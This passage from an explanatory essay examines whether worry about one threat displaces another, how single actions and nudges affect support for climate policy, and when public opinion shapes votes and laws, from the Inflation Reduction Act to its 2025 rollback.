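But surveys may also miss a real fall in worry. Suppose that Ruth felt uneasy about the climate once a week in 2019 and never thought about it in April 2020. She could truthfully tell a survey both times that she was "somewhat" worried, because she was reporting a settled opinion and not how she had felt that week. Evensen and colleagues recommended measures of worry that rely more on emotion. A study that messaged people at random moments to ask what was bothering them would come closer to measuring those feelings, and in April 2020 it might have found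 less worry about climate change than the surveys did.

Even allowing for this, the evidence from COVID-19 supports the finite pool of attention hypothesis much better than the finite pool of worry hypothesis. The survey results also make Weber's warning about side effects less alarming. A campaign that frightened people about AI would probably not lower the worry about climate change they report in surveys, though they might talk about it less.

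### Warnings about AI and concern about its present harms

Some critics similarly argue that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts from harm that AI systems are already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens in individuals. According to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom saw different descriptions of AI's risks.

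According to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), warnings about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about current harms. Hoes wrote in a social media post that the participants consistently put present threats, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, ahead of future ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes her post and argues that worries about AI generally reinforce one another.

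In these experiments, Hoes and Gilardi decided what each person read, so they can say that the warnings caused the extra concern about catastrophe and that this did not reduce people's other concerns. The pandemic studies lacked this advantage because researchers could not control who lived through COVID-19.

Extinction and biased hiring software are both dangers of AI, and a reader who becomes suspicious of the technology may worry about both. The experiments therefore do not show whether fear of AI would displace worry about something unrelated, such as a pandemic. The COVID-19 studies are closer evidence on that question, although they concern a different pair of threats. Reading a description once also cannot reproduce the effect of hearing about extinction every day for a year. Hoes herself was cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"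 come at the expense of attention to present problems.

Institutions may be distracted even when individuals are not. A newspaper has limited space, and a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend it on hiring software. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues have argued that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, concluded that attention to present harms had not decreased, and had in some cases grown alongside the discussion of existential risk. That counts against distraction, but attention to AI as a whole was growing at the time, and present harms might have received even more of it without the discussion of existential risk.

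### Priority falls even when worry doesn't

None of these studies tests whether people can have only a limited number of priorities. Hoes and Gilardi and most of the COVID-19 researchers measured concern, and people can become more concerned about several things at once. Beiser-McGrath did measure priority, but his questions made respondents choose between priorities. They could name only one issue as the most important, and they could move toward the environment on his scale only by moving away from economic growth.

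Suppose Ruth rates her worry about rent at 7 out of 10 and her worry about the climate at 5. Then a pandemic begins, and she rates her worry about it at 9. The pandemic also makes her more anxious in general, so her worry about the climate rises to 6, as affect generalization predicts. But the climate is now her third-biggest worry instead of her second, so a survey that recorded only her top two would make it look as if she had lost interest in it.

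The one-point fall that Beiser-McGrath found is therefore no evidence of a finite pool of worry, and it could have happened even if worry about the climate had risen. His other results suggest that money concerns contributed a lot to the change. People who became very concerned about meeting their living costs, but had not been concerned before the pandemic, moved strongly toward putting growth first. The share of people naming climate change or the environment as the most important issue fell more among left-wing voters, who had been more likely to name it before the pandemic. He also assumes that nothing else changed people's priorities over those months, but an election campaign was beginning in November 2019, and parties may have been talking about the climate more than usual.

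A better test would ask the same people Pew's question before and after a new threat appeared. That question lets people call any number of goals a top priority, so if fewer of them called climate change one afterward, the question's format alone would not explain the drop.

A limited capacity for worry isn't needed to explain why people can accept a risk without making it a priority. Ruth can worry about the climate, and even become more worried, while still ranking it below rent. For that to change, a campaign would have to make her worry about the climate more than about rent, or rents would have to fall.

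## Does taking one step reduce support for further steps?

People may also accept a risk without making it a priority because taking one protective step relieves their worry. This idea, called the single action bias, comes from a small survey of farmers. Later experiments show that reminding people of their past efforts, or offering them a cheap policy, can reduce their support for a stronger policy. On average, though, acting on a problem at home has almost no effect on what people want the government to do.

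### The Illinois farmers

After taking her first faculty job at the University of Illinois in the late 1980s, Elke Weber joined agricultural economists there who wanted to know whether local farmers thought about climate change, according to Financial Advisor's *Climate change measures are a lot more popular than Americans think*. *Perception and expectation of climate change* (1998) describes the research on 48 farmers, about half of whom did not believe in global warming.

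According to Weber's later summary, farmers concerned about climate change usually did one of three things. Some changed how they grew their crops, for example by irrigating. Others changed how they sold them, for example by using the futures market to fix a price before the harvest. The rest lobbied for government measures such as ethanol taxes. Hardly any farmer did more than one of these, although a combination might have protected them better. Farmers who had started irrigating, for instance, seldom also lobbied the government.

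Weber bases her explanation on the view that worry drives people to protect themselves. In her account, fear of climate change raises an "impending danger flag", which comes down once a farmer takes any protective action, even an ineffective one. She thought this had served our ancestors well because one action was generally enough against the dangers they faced.

Financial Advisor's account of the surveys allows for another explanation. Finding one technique they liked seemed to make farmers overlook other options. These farmers could have been as worried as ever but stopped looking, in which case a list of options would help them more than another warning.

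A survey taken once can't show that the first step prevented the second. A farmer might also report only one action because he had spent all his money on a pump or because he distrusted the government. To show that acting reduces worry, Weber would have needed to measure the farmers' worry before and after they acted, and ideally to decide at random who acted first. She wrote only that the first action "presumably" reduces worry. The farmers' memories were also unreliable. In *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* (2010), she noted that farmers who believed the climate was changing recalled a trend in the weather of the previous seven growing seasons, while those who believed it was constant recalled no trend. Both groups made errors of about the same size.

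Weber found further support in Argentina, where farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) or to buy crop insurance (−0.47). But farmers who can store grain may need insurance less. She also cited radiologists, who often stop searching an X-ray after they find one abnormality and so miss others. This may be the same habit of stopping early, but finding an abnormality is unlikely to make a radiologist less worried.

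Unlike the farmers, people in 26 pooled studies who did one thing for the environment were slightly more likely to do others, with an average correlation of 0.16. This doesn't refute Weber, because people who care about the environment will do more of all these things, which could hide a small tendency to stop after one step.

### Moral licensing and reduced risk

Moral licensing is the feeling that a good deed earns a person the right to do less afterward, or even to act selfishly. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) gives the example of eating cake after exercising. Similarly, a person might save electricity for a month and then book a long flight without guilt, while worrying about the climate as much as before. *Can't Hurt, Might Help* (Lacasse, 2017) describes a campaign that persuaded people to use less water, after which they used more electricity. The difference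 between these people and a comparison group disappeared once the campaign stopped giving them feedback.

A person may also stop because the first step worked. Suppose drought costs a farmer $10,000 a year on average. Irrigation would cost him $4,000 a year and cut his losses to $2,000. Insurance would cost $3,000 a year and repay 80% of his losses. Before he irrigates, the insurance would repay an average of $8,000 a year, so it is worth buying. Afterward it would repay only $1,600, so he is right not to buy it. If the insurer then cut the price to $1,000 because irrigated fields are safer, it would be worth buying again. A farmer who ignored that offer because he no longer felt alarmed would be showing single action bias.

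| Explanation | Why the person stops | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Single action bias | Acting has removed the feeling of alarm | Worry falls after any step, including a useless one |
| Moral licensing | A good deed seems to have earned a rest | Feeling virtuous reduces further effort, even if worry stays the same |
| Reduced risk | The remaining danger no longer justifies the cost | People stop after effective steps and continue after ineffective ones |

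The third explanation can justify a farmer's decision about his own fields, but not a voter's decision to oppose a carbon tax because she has unplugged her television. One household's energy savings make almost no difference to the climate, so they don't make the tax unnecessary.

### Energy saving in Japan

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, Japan shut down most of its reactors, and a movement called *setsuden* ("power saving") urged people to use less air-conditioning, turn off lights and unplug appliances. Roughly four years later, Seth Werfel, then a graduate student in political science, surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan. He gave half of them a checklist of energy-saving actions and asked them to tick the ones they had taken during the campaign. The others received either only a description of the campaign or no information about it, according to Scientific American's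 *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. He then asked everyone about raising taxes on carbon emissions.

People who had filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax, according to Stanford University's *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017). They were also more likely to consider individual actions more important than the government's, and they ranked energy and the environment lower among national priorities. Filling in a short checklist can therefore widen the gap between accepting a risk and making it a priority, at least for the length of a survey.

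Werfel chose at random who got the checklist, so he could conclude that it caused the difference. But both groups had presumably saved about the same amount of energy years earlier, and only one of them had just been reminded of it. The experiment therefore measured the effect of thinking about past efforts, which may differ from the effect of making them.

Werfel's explanation was that people felt they had already made enough progress. In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), he reported larger effects among people who had taken more of the actions. He also sent the checklist to about 200 people who had first answered without one, and support for government action fell most among those who ticked the most boxes. But this group was small, and people who save a lot of energy may differ from others in many ways.

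A checklist with only one very easy action on it made no significant difference to support for the tax. This is hard to reconcile with the single action bias, in which one step is supposed to be enough to relieve people's worry. Werfel also tested the moral licensing explanation, that feeling morally good made people oppose government action, but the result was inconclusive. The psychologist Susan Clayton, who was not involved in the study, suggested to Scientific American that people want to do their share and no more, because they don't want others to take advantage of their efforts. On that view, people who have filled in a long checklist may oppose the tax because it seems unfair to ask them for more.

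### A cheap policy beside an expensive one

Governments also offer people easy steps, such as nudges. A nudge is a slight push that leaves people free to choose, such as a utility bill that compares a household's energy use with its neighbours' (Raimi, 2021, *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*). Six experiments published in 2019 tested whether a nudge can weaken support for a carbon tax. Participants decided, as if they were policymakers, which measures to adopt. The nudge would enrol electricity customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out, and the tax was $40 per ton of carbon.

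In the first experiment, 70% supported the tax when it was the only measure on offer, but 55% did when they could also choose the nudge, even though they could choose both. A repeat of the experiment with 800 people used two descriptions of the tax. Support fell by about eight points under each description, although neither fall was statistically significant on its own.

They then tested whether any second measure would have the same effect. Support for the tax fell from 45% to 26% when the second measure was a green energy nudge, but was 44% when it was a nudge to save for retirement. The drop evidently wasn't just reluctance to adopt two policies at once.

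The order of the questions also affected support for the tax. Sixty-one percent supported it when they considered it first, compared with 43% when they had already decided on the nudge. Support for the nudge stayed at around 86% in either order. If one decision were enough to end people's interest in the problem, considering the tax first should have reduced support for the nudge, so the researchers rejected the single action bias as an explanation. But the nudge places almost no burden on people, so even someone who no longer felt alarmed might have agreed to it.

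The researchers concluded that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem at little cost. Participants in the first experiment rated it about as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. It rose to 72% when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve, and to 73% when they instead explained that revenue from the tax could reduce other taxes. Neither explanation lowered support for the nudge. The participants reasoned like the farmer who skips insurance because he has irrigation, but they overestimated how much the nudge would achieve.

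### The average effect of personal action

In psychology, "behavioural spillover" is the effect of an intervention on later behaviour that it did not target (Truelove, Carrico and colleagues, 2014). Spillover is positive if, for example, saving energy makes people more likely to save water or support a carbon tax, and negative if it makes them less likely to.

*Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 77 results from 22 studies. It included only studies in which the first behaviour had changed, so its estimate does not depend on reminders alone. The first behaviour raised people's intentions to do something else for the environment by 0.17 standard deviations, which would give the average person in the treated group stronger intentions than about 57% of the comparison group. The effect was −0.03 on what people went on to do and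 −0.01 on policy support, which is practically nothing.

Other researchers later updated this work with 38 studies and 26,613 participants. They found strong evidence of no spillover to behaviour and weak evidence of no spillover to intentions. By comparison, introducing the nudge reduced support for the carbon tax by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. People seem more willing to treat one government policy as a substitute for another than to treat their own recycling as a substitute.

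Positive and negative effects can cancel out, leaving an average near zero. Maki and colleagues found that positive spillover was most likely when a campaign appealed to people's own motivation and when the two behaviours were similar. Sparkman and colleagues tried to produce both positive and negative spillover in one experiment with 3,373 adults from states in the eastern half of the US. One group filled in a checklist of 13 ways to save energy, much like Werfel's. A second group filled in the checklist and then wrote a sentence or two about how these actions related to "your values and who you are". A third group did neither.

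Everyone then rated a carbon tax of $50 per ton in their own state. The tax was described as paid either by individuals, at an average of about $60 a month, or by industries. In this experiment and a second one, the checklist reduced support only when individuals would pay and participants had not connected their actions with their values. Participants who had made that connection became more supportive and tended to see even a costly tax as an expression of who they were.

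So Werfel may have found a real effect in a situation where it was especially likely. His checklist didn't cover people's reasons for saving energy, and many had saved it to prevent blackouts. A carbon tax will seem like more of the same to Ruth if she turns off the lights because she thinks of herself as someone who protects the climate, but not if she does it to avoid a blackout.

Truelove, Yeung and colleagues (2016), in *From plastic bottle recycling to policy support*, found negative spillover only among Democrats. Those who recycled a water bottle were less supportive of a green fund than those in the comparison group, and they identified less strongly as environmentalists. Republicans and independents showed no spillover. This is a concern for campaigners because most of the political demand for climate policy comes from Democrats.

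Supporting a policy in a survey takes less effort than voting or protesting for it, and there is less evidence about voting and protesting. Stanford University's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* (2025) reported that campaigns focusing only on personal behaviour can make people less willing to vote or protest over the climate. In an experiment with 125 people, Lacasse found partial evidence that green habits can increase some kinds of political action.

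### Adapting to climate change and preventing it

Farmers can respond to climate change by cutting their emissions (mitigation) or by protecting themselves from its effects (adaptation). Some researchers feared that people who learned how to adapt would see less need to cut emissions. Psychologists call this risk compensation, and it resembles the reduced-risk explanation for stopping. A discussion of floods and drainage could instead remind people how serious the threat is and make them more willing to prevent it (a risk salience effect).

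Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, tested both ideas on 513 Norwegian horticultural farmers, most of whom grew vegetables or potatoes. Two groups each watched a different 90-second video about cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil. One video presented cover crops as a way to reduce climate change. The other described how vulnerable farms were and presented cover crops as protection. A third group saw no video.

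The researchers then asked about a national agreement to cut emissions from farming. Among the 369 farmers who answered, support was 54% for those who had seen no video, 66% for those who had seen the mitigation video and 75% for those who had seen the adaptation video. Only the adaptation video made a statistically significant difference. It also increased farmers' concern about local effects of climate change, as the risk salience explanation predicts. But it did not persuade farmers who had strongly opposed the agreement beforehand.

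Earlier experiments with the general public had similar results. Byfuglien and colleagues cite one in which answering questions about rising seas and local adaptation made people more willing to reduce emissions, and another in which mock newspaper articles about helping farmers adapt raised support for cutting emissions from agriculture. In a series of five experiments in four countries, two showed a positive effect.

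None of this shows what happens after a farmer has adapted. The researchers measured the Norwegians' support immediately after they watched a short video. Someone who has paid for drainage and seen his fields survive a wet spring might feel safer than someone who has only heard about the danger. The videos also did not change what farmers did. About half had said they intended to apply for a subsidy for planting cover crops, but only between 15% and 17% of each group later applied.

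Jorie Knook, Zack Dorner and Philip Stahlmann-Brown, who work in New Zealand, asked some people in the agricultural sector to think about easy, low-cost ways to cut emissions before asking them about national climate policy. Their paper, *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), reports that this reduced support for the policy. *Crowding out*, from Stahlmann-Brown's institute, Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research, explains that a first action may make people less worried and therefore less likely to think a policy is needed. The Norwegian video may have had the opposite effect because it described a threat as well as a remedy.

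### Can one government measure end public pressure?

Campaigners sometimes fear that if a government takes one visible but weak step, the public will lose interest. This extends the single action bias from people who act to people who watch someone else act. The idea is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. The researchers asked people about their own behaviour or about policies that did not yet exist, and did not track public pressure on a real government before and after it acted.

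In Wlezien's model of problem status, taking one step could reduce support for further steps even if people are reasonable. Once prices had settled, climate change was Ruth's most important problem, with a score of 1.80 (a weight of 0.30 times a gap of 6). Suppose the government announces a climate programme that will achieve nothing. If Ruth believes it has narrowed the gap to 4, the score falls to 1.20, below healthcare at 1.35, and she starts naming healthcare as the most important problem. Her change of priority would be sensible if the programme had really narrowed the gap.

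The nudge experiments come closest to this situation, because the false hope they revealed came from a government policy. One of them included 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that involved policy. Support for a carbon tax was 76% among those who considered it first and 59% among those who considered the nudge first. The fall was also significant among those with policy experience alone. A weak measure might therefore reduce officials' support for a strong one even if public pressure continued. But the choices were hypothetical, and respondents knew that no legislature would act on them.

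A direct test would need a real measure that many people had not heard about. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of a sample about it, then compare how many people in each half wrote to their representatives or donated to a campaign for something stronger. One candidate is the voluntary accord on AI that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Researchers could also tell some of the people who heard about the measure how little it required, since a similar correction restored support for the carbon tax. If people told only about the measure wrote fewer letters than people told nothing, but people also told about its limits did not, false hope would explain the drop better than relief from worry.

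## When public concern changes votes and laws

Letters and donations get a politician's attention partly because they are a sign of how people will vote. A politician deciding whether to back a law can estimate how backing it would affect her share of the vote if she knows how many voters support and oppose it, and how many in each group would change their vote over it.

### The vote calculation

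Let *s* be the share of voters who favour the law and *f* the fraction of them who would switch to her if she backed it. Let *o* be the share who oppose it and *g* the fraction of them who would switch away from her if she did.

change in her vote share = (*s* × *f*) − (*o* × *g*)

Suppose 80% of voters favour a law and 1% of them would change their vote over it, while 20% oppose it and 10% of them would change theirs. A politician who backs the law gains 0.8 percentage points from supporters and loses 2 points from opponents, so she loses 1.2 points overall by siding with the majority.

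She would break even if 2.5% of the law's supporters were willing to switch. Raising support for the law from 80% to 90% might help her much less, because the easiest opponents to persuade are probably those who care least. If so, she would still lose the 2% of voters who would desert her over the law, for a net loss of 1.1 points. Ruth wouldn't add to the votes gained from supporters, because she votes for the same party whatever it does about the climate.

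American gun laws are a real example. After a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, around 90% of Americans supported expanded background checks for gun buyers, but the proposal failed in the Senate. Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2013), in *The U.S. Senate's failure to pass gun control legislation*, explained the defeat by noting that some voters care far more about guns than others do, and that each voter has only one vote to judge a politician's record on every issue.

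*Guns and Votes* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2014) tested this explanation using the timing of Senate elections. A third of senators face election every two years, so whenever the Senate votes on guns, some members are close to an election and others are years away from one. Senators were more likely to vote for the pro-gun side when their own election was approaching, even when the same senator was compared at different times. Only Democrats changed sides, and only in states with a medium-sized group of pro-gun voters. Presumably a tiny group can't threaten a senator's re-election, while a very large one influences her throughout her six-year term.

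The same calculation can work in favour of environmental laws. In *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019), the researchers extended their study to the environment and abortion. They found that Republican senators became more supportive of environmental protection as their elections approached. An approaching election made no difference on abortion, where both sides have committed voters.

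Politicians also have to guess how people will vote. In *Frustrated Majorities*, Seth Hill argues that candidates sometimes side with a minority that feels strongly about an issue because they can be more certain of winning its votes. He doesn't regard this as a failure of democracy. A law that slightly pleases 80% of people and ruins the other 20% may be a bad law, even though most people support it.

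### Does policy follow public opinion?

The calculation implies that majorities should get their way more often on issues that their members vote on. Most of the research supports this. Page and Shapiro compared American opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979 and found that they tended to change in the same direction, especially after large, lasting changes in opinion on salient issues. They also found that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion. A 2003 review of research in major journals concluded that public opinion substantially affects policy, especially on salient issues, and that the effect remains strong after allowing for the activities of parties and interest groups. The review also cautioned that these conclusions might not apply widely beyond the issues that researchers had studied.

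A government can respond to opinion and still often ignore the majority. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated support for 39 policies in each American state. States where a policy had more support were much more likely to have adopted it, but policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. These findings are compatible. If states passed a certain law only once support reached 65%, only the states where it was most popular would have the law, but every state with support between 50% and 65% would lack a law that most of its people wanted.

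Lax and Phillips found that policy matched majority opinion more often on salient issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* later found some improvement in this match on seven prominent health and immigration policies. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was large.

*Democracy's Denominator* (Barabas, 2016) challenged this research because pollsters choose what to ask about, and their choices may not match what politicians are deciding. Barabas started instead from hundreds of issues on the national agenda between 1947 and 2000, and found that opinion was mostly unrelated to what the government did. On the most salient issues, which attracted heavy media coverage, greater public support was associated with a lower chance of getting the policy. One possible reason is that the press covers political conflict, and a policy that both parties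 accept may pass without much notice. In that case, salience would be a sign of strong opposition and would not itself cause the majority to lose.

Public concern is more clearly connected to what politicians discuss. *Who Leads?*, a study of politicians and the public on social media, describes earlier research in which the share of people naming a subject as the country's most important problem in Gallup polls rose and fell with its share of congressional hearings. This was true of the economy, health, the environment and foreign trade. But a hearing is only an early step, and Congress can hold many without passing a law.

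### Whose opinion counts?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page challenged the idea that policy follows public opinion in their 2014 article *Testing Theories of American Politics*. They concluded that economic elites and business groups have substantial independent influence on American policy and that average citizens have little or none, as Bashir (2015) recounted in a critique. Gilens had collected polls on 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002. For each policy, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether it took effect within four years.

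Rich and poor Americans usually want the same things, so Gilens also analyzed separately the policies on which two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that restricting the analysis this way can make the poor look powerless when they aren't. The four invented policies below show how.

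| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reform | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Tax cut | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Rent aid | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Student aid | 70% | 50% | 30% |

The affluent like bank reform and the tax cut more than the poor do. Of those two, the one with more support among the poor is more likely to pass. The same is true of rent aid and student aid, which the poor like more than the affluent do. But when all four are combined, support among the poor seems to make no difference. The policies that 30% and 70% of the poor support each have a 30% chance of passing, and the two that half of them support average 30%. The chance still rises from 20% to 40% as support among the affluent grows. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

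The invented numbers would also fit a government that listened only to the affluent, since the chance of passing rises with affluent support whatever the poor think. Enns found the same ambiguity in Gilens' data. When he simulated a government that gave rich and poor equal influence, Gilens' method showed almost no influence for the poor. When he corrected for the paradox and simulated a government that ignored the poor, the poor appeared to have influence. He concluded that these data can't show which income group policymakers respond to.

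Enns then treated the public as a single group and compared its influence with that of 43 interest groups. Policies were more likely to pass when the public supported them and also when business groups did, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. He also pointed out that a family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Gilens' data therefore didn't measure the influence of billionaires.

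In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed the same policies and found that the affluent and the middle class nearly always agreed. When they disagreed, the affluent won only slightly more often. Gilens had already argued in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015), a reply to Enns, that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but perhaps because the rich want them too. If he is right, a majority could stop getting the policies it wants once the rich no longer want them.

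### Demand falls when government acts

Even a government that follows opinion closely can reduce the public's demand for more. Wlezien proposed a thermostatic model of this in 1995. A person in a cold house wants more heat, and stops asking for it once the room is warm. As he sets it out in *On Policy Responsiveness*, the change that people want (*R*) is the difference between the amount of policy they would like (*P\**) and the amount they have (*P*):

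*R* = *P\** − *P*

Suppose the public wants the government to spend $100 billion a year on clean energy, and the government spends $60 billion. Many people will tell pollsters that it spends too little. If spending rises to $90 billion, fewer people will say so because the gap has shrunk from $40 billion to $10 billion, although nobody has changed their mind about the right amount. If spending reaches $120 billion, the public will want cuts. A fall in demand after a new law is therefore not, by itself, a sign of false hope or single action bias.

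The thermostatic model of public opinion works only if people notice what the government is doing. Wlezien thinks most people have limited information about policy, even on the most salient issues, though the public as a whole responds to policy changes in some areas. Survey answers can also depend on whether the question mentions cost. People who say the government spends too little often become less enthusiastic when they are told that spending more would mean higher taxes, more debt or cuts elsewhere.

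Elections can reinforce the effect. Wlezien cites evidence that American governing parties lose votes when they push policy too far. A party that passes an ambitious climate law may therefore please some of its supporters while giving its opponents a stronger reason to vote.

### Did climate opinion decide the 2020 election?

Fewer than 5% of Americans named climate change as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2023 and 2024 surveys, according to The Invading Sea (2024), a Florida climate news site. Even so, the environmental scientist Matthew Burgess and his colleagues estimate that opinions about climate change may have given Joe Biden enough extra votes to win in 2020.

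*Climate change opinion and recent presidential elections*, by Burgess, Suarez and Dancer, used surveys of 7,607 voters in 2016 and 4,513 in 2020, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Climate concerns are driving small but pivotal shifts in voting choices* (2024). The surveys recorded people's votes, demographics and opinions on 22 issues, including how important they considered climate change. The paper reported that 67% of voters in 2020 called climate change somewhat or very important, and that 77% of those voters supported Biden.

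These two percentages don't show that climate change changed anyone's vote. Their product is about 52% of all voters, roughly Biden's share of the national vote. Unless the sample leaned toward him, nearly all of his supporters must have called climate change important, including lifelong Democrats who would have voted for him anyway.

The researchers therefore had to separate climate opinion from everything else that makes a person vote Democratic. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of voting for a candidate change with one characteristic while the others stay the same. In effect, it compares voters with similar backgrounds and similar views on immigration, taxes and other issues who disagree about the climate. If those who call climate change important still vote for Biden more often, the characteristics the researchers matched can't explain the difference. They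 also used a probability forest, which combines many decision trees that each sort voters by a series of characteristics. It can detect more complicated patterns, such as an opinion that affects votes in only one age group.

Climate opinion was one of the strongest predictors of the vote in both of the study's methods, and it was stronger in 2020 than in 2016. The effect was particularly large among independents. Biden led by 72 points among independents who called climate change very important, compared with 75 points among all voters who did, according to a passage from the study quoted in The Jerusalem Post. Independents are useful to examine because they have no declared party to explain their vote, but many of them reliably support one party, and those who care most about the climate probably lean Democratic.

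The researchers estimated that climate opinion shifted the popular vote margin toward Democrats by at least three percentage points. Biden won Georgia, Arizona, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan by less than three points each. These six states gave him 79 of his 306 electoral votes, and he needed 270 to win. If the shift was three points in every state, he would have lost the election without it.

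This estimate depends on how well the voters were matched. Two voters can give the same answers on 21 other issues and still differ in how much they trust Democrats, which could affect both their climate rating and their vote. Some voters may also have decided to support Biden first and then adopted his view of the climate. A stricter test would be to record people's climate opinions at one election and check who had changed parties by the next.

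Burgess (2024) suggested that a Republican candidate who denies that climate change is a problem might put off even moderate voters who care more about other issues. Gallup's 1% would not include these voters, but the vote calculation would. Donald Trump's victory in 2024 is consistent with this, because climate opinion could have gained the Democrats a few points while something else lost them more.

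### Who leads, the public or the politicians?

If politicians shape what voters think about the climate, the vote calculation can't treat public opinion as fixed. In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of how threatened Americans felt by climate change from 2002 to 2010, then tested what made it rise and fall. Extreme weather had no detectable effect on national concern, and scientific information had very little effect.

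Economic conditions and cues from political leaders had the largest effects on public concern about climate change. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress spoke out on the issue and fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills. Media coverage also affected concern, but the amount of coverage depended heavily on what politicians did and on the economy.

Leaders may also speak about climate change more often when they sense that voters are interested, so some of the influence may run from the public to them. National averages over nine years can't fully separate the two directions. Still, the result helps explain why the parties have moved so far apart on climate change despite experiencing the same weather. It also weakens the estimate for 2020. If voters call climate change very important because Democratic leaders do, the rating partly measures party loyalty.

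The finding can be reconciled with Page and Shapiro's view that opinion affects policy more than policy affects opinion. Politicians could use speeches to persuade their own voters to care about the climate, then make policy in response to the concern they had helped to create. People in a committed issue public should be harder to persuade, since Krosnick found that their attitudes resist change.

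People also misjudge what other people want. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked more than 6,000 Americans what share of the country supported policies such as a carbon tax and renewable energy projects on public land. Actual support ranged from 66% to 80%, but the average guess was between 37% and 43%. Even supporters tended to think they were in the minority.

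Someone who wrongly believes that few others agree with her has less reason to raise the subject or join a campaign. The mistake may therefore help keep people silent, which makes it harder for anyone to discover. Wlezien cites several studies in which politicians also misjudged what their constituents wanted, though they tend to be more accurate on the issues that voters care about.

Correcting these mistakes about public support would not necessarily change a politician's vote. A senator who thought 40% of her state supported a carbon tax might reconsider when she learned the true figure was 70%. But she would still want to know how many of those supporters would switch parties over it, which a poll of support doesn't measure.

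### The Inflation Reduction Act

In August 2022, President Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in US history, four months after voters had ranked global warming near the bottom of a long list of issues. According to estimates at the time, the law would provide about $370 billion over ten years for energy and climate, mostly through tax credits, including those for wind farms, solar panels, battery factories and electric cars.

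No Republican in Congress voted for the Inflation Reduction Act. Democrats used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke a 50–50 tie. The law could therefore pass without broad public demand, as long as every Democratic senator supported it. Those senators belonged to a party whose most committed supporters strongly favoured action on climate change.

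The law's design also kept opposition down. A carbon tax raises the price of fuel, which people notice every time they fill a tank. A tax credit gives money to people who install solar panels and spreads the cost among taxpayers. In the vote calculation, a subsidy reduces the fraction of opponents who would switch, even if it wins few new supporters. The law's name had the same effect because it referred to a problem that voters did rank highly.

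In July 2025 a Republican Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which ended many of the clean-energy tax credits, and President Trump signed it. Buyers of electric cars lost their credit after September 2025, and homeowners lost theirs for solar panels after December. Wind and solar developers had to start building within a year or finish by the end of 2027 to keep theirs. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal power, batteries and carbon capture mostly survived, though with new restrictions. The Senate again divided 50–50, and this time Vice President JD Vance broke the tie.

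Republicans seem to have risked few votes by cutting the climate credits. Most people who cared strongly about the climate already voted for Democrats, so Republicans had few of their votes to lose. Few Republican voters considered global warming very important to their vote. People are also unlikely to punish a politician for removing a benefit they don't know they have, and in a July 2023 Washington Post–University of Maryland poll, about seven in ten Americans said they knew little or nothing about the law that provided the credits.

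In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter supporting energy tax credits, and clean energy companies had invested heavily in Republican districts. But only two House Republicans voted against the final bill, so at least 19 of the 21 signers voted for it. The bill also contained tax cuts that mattered more to their voters and to their party's leaders. Like the voters Bouton and colleagues describe, these members had one vote to cast on many issues.

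However, low public priority can't explain why Congress passed the law in 2022 and cut it back in 2025, because climate change ranked low in both years. The party in control had changed. Any law that one party passes without the other is vulnerable when the other party takes control.

Healthcare is a useful comparison because the public ranks it much higher. In 2017 Republicans tried to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act, which Democrats had also passed without Republican votes. After months of protests and angry public meetings, the repeal failed in the Senate by one vote. This suggests that a law on a subject people vote about is harder to undo. But high priority doesn't guarantee protection, since the 2025 act also cut spending on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, by hundreds of billions of dollars over ten years.

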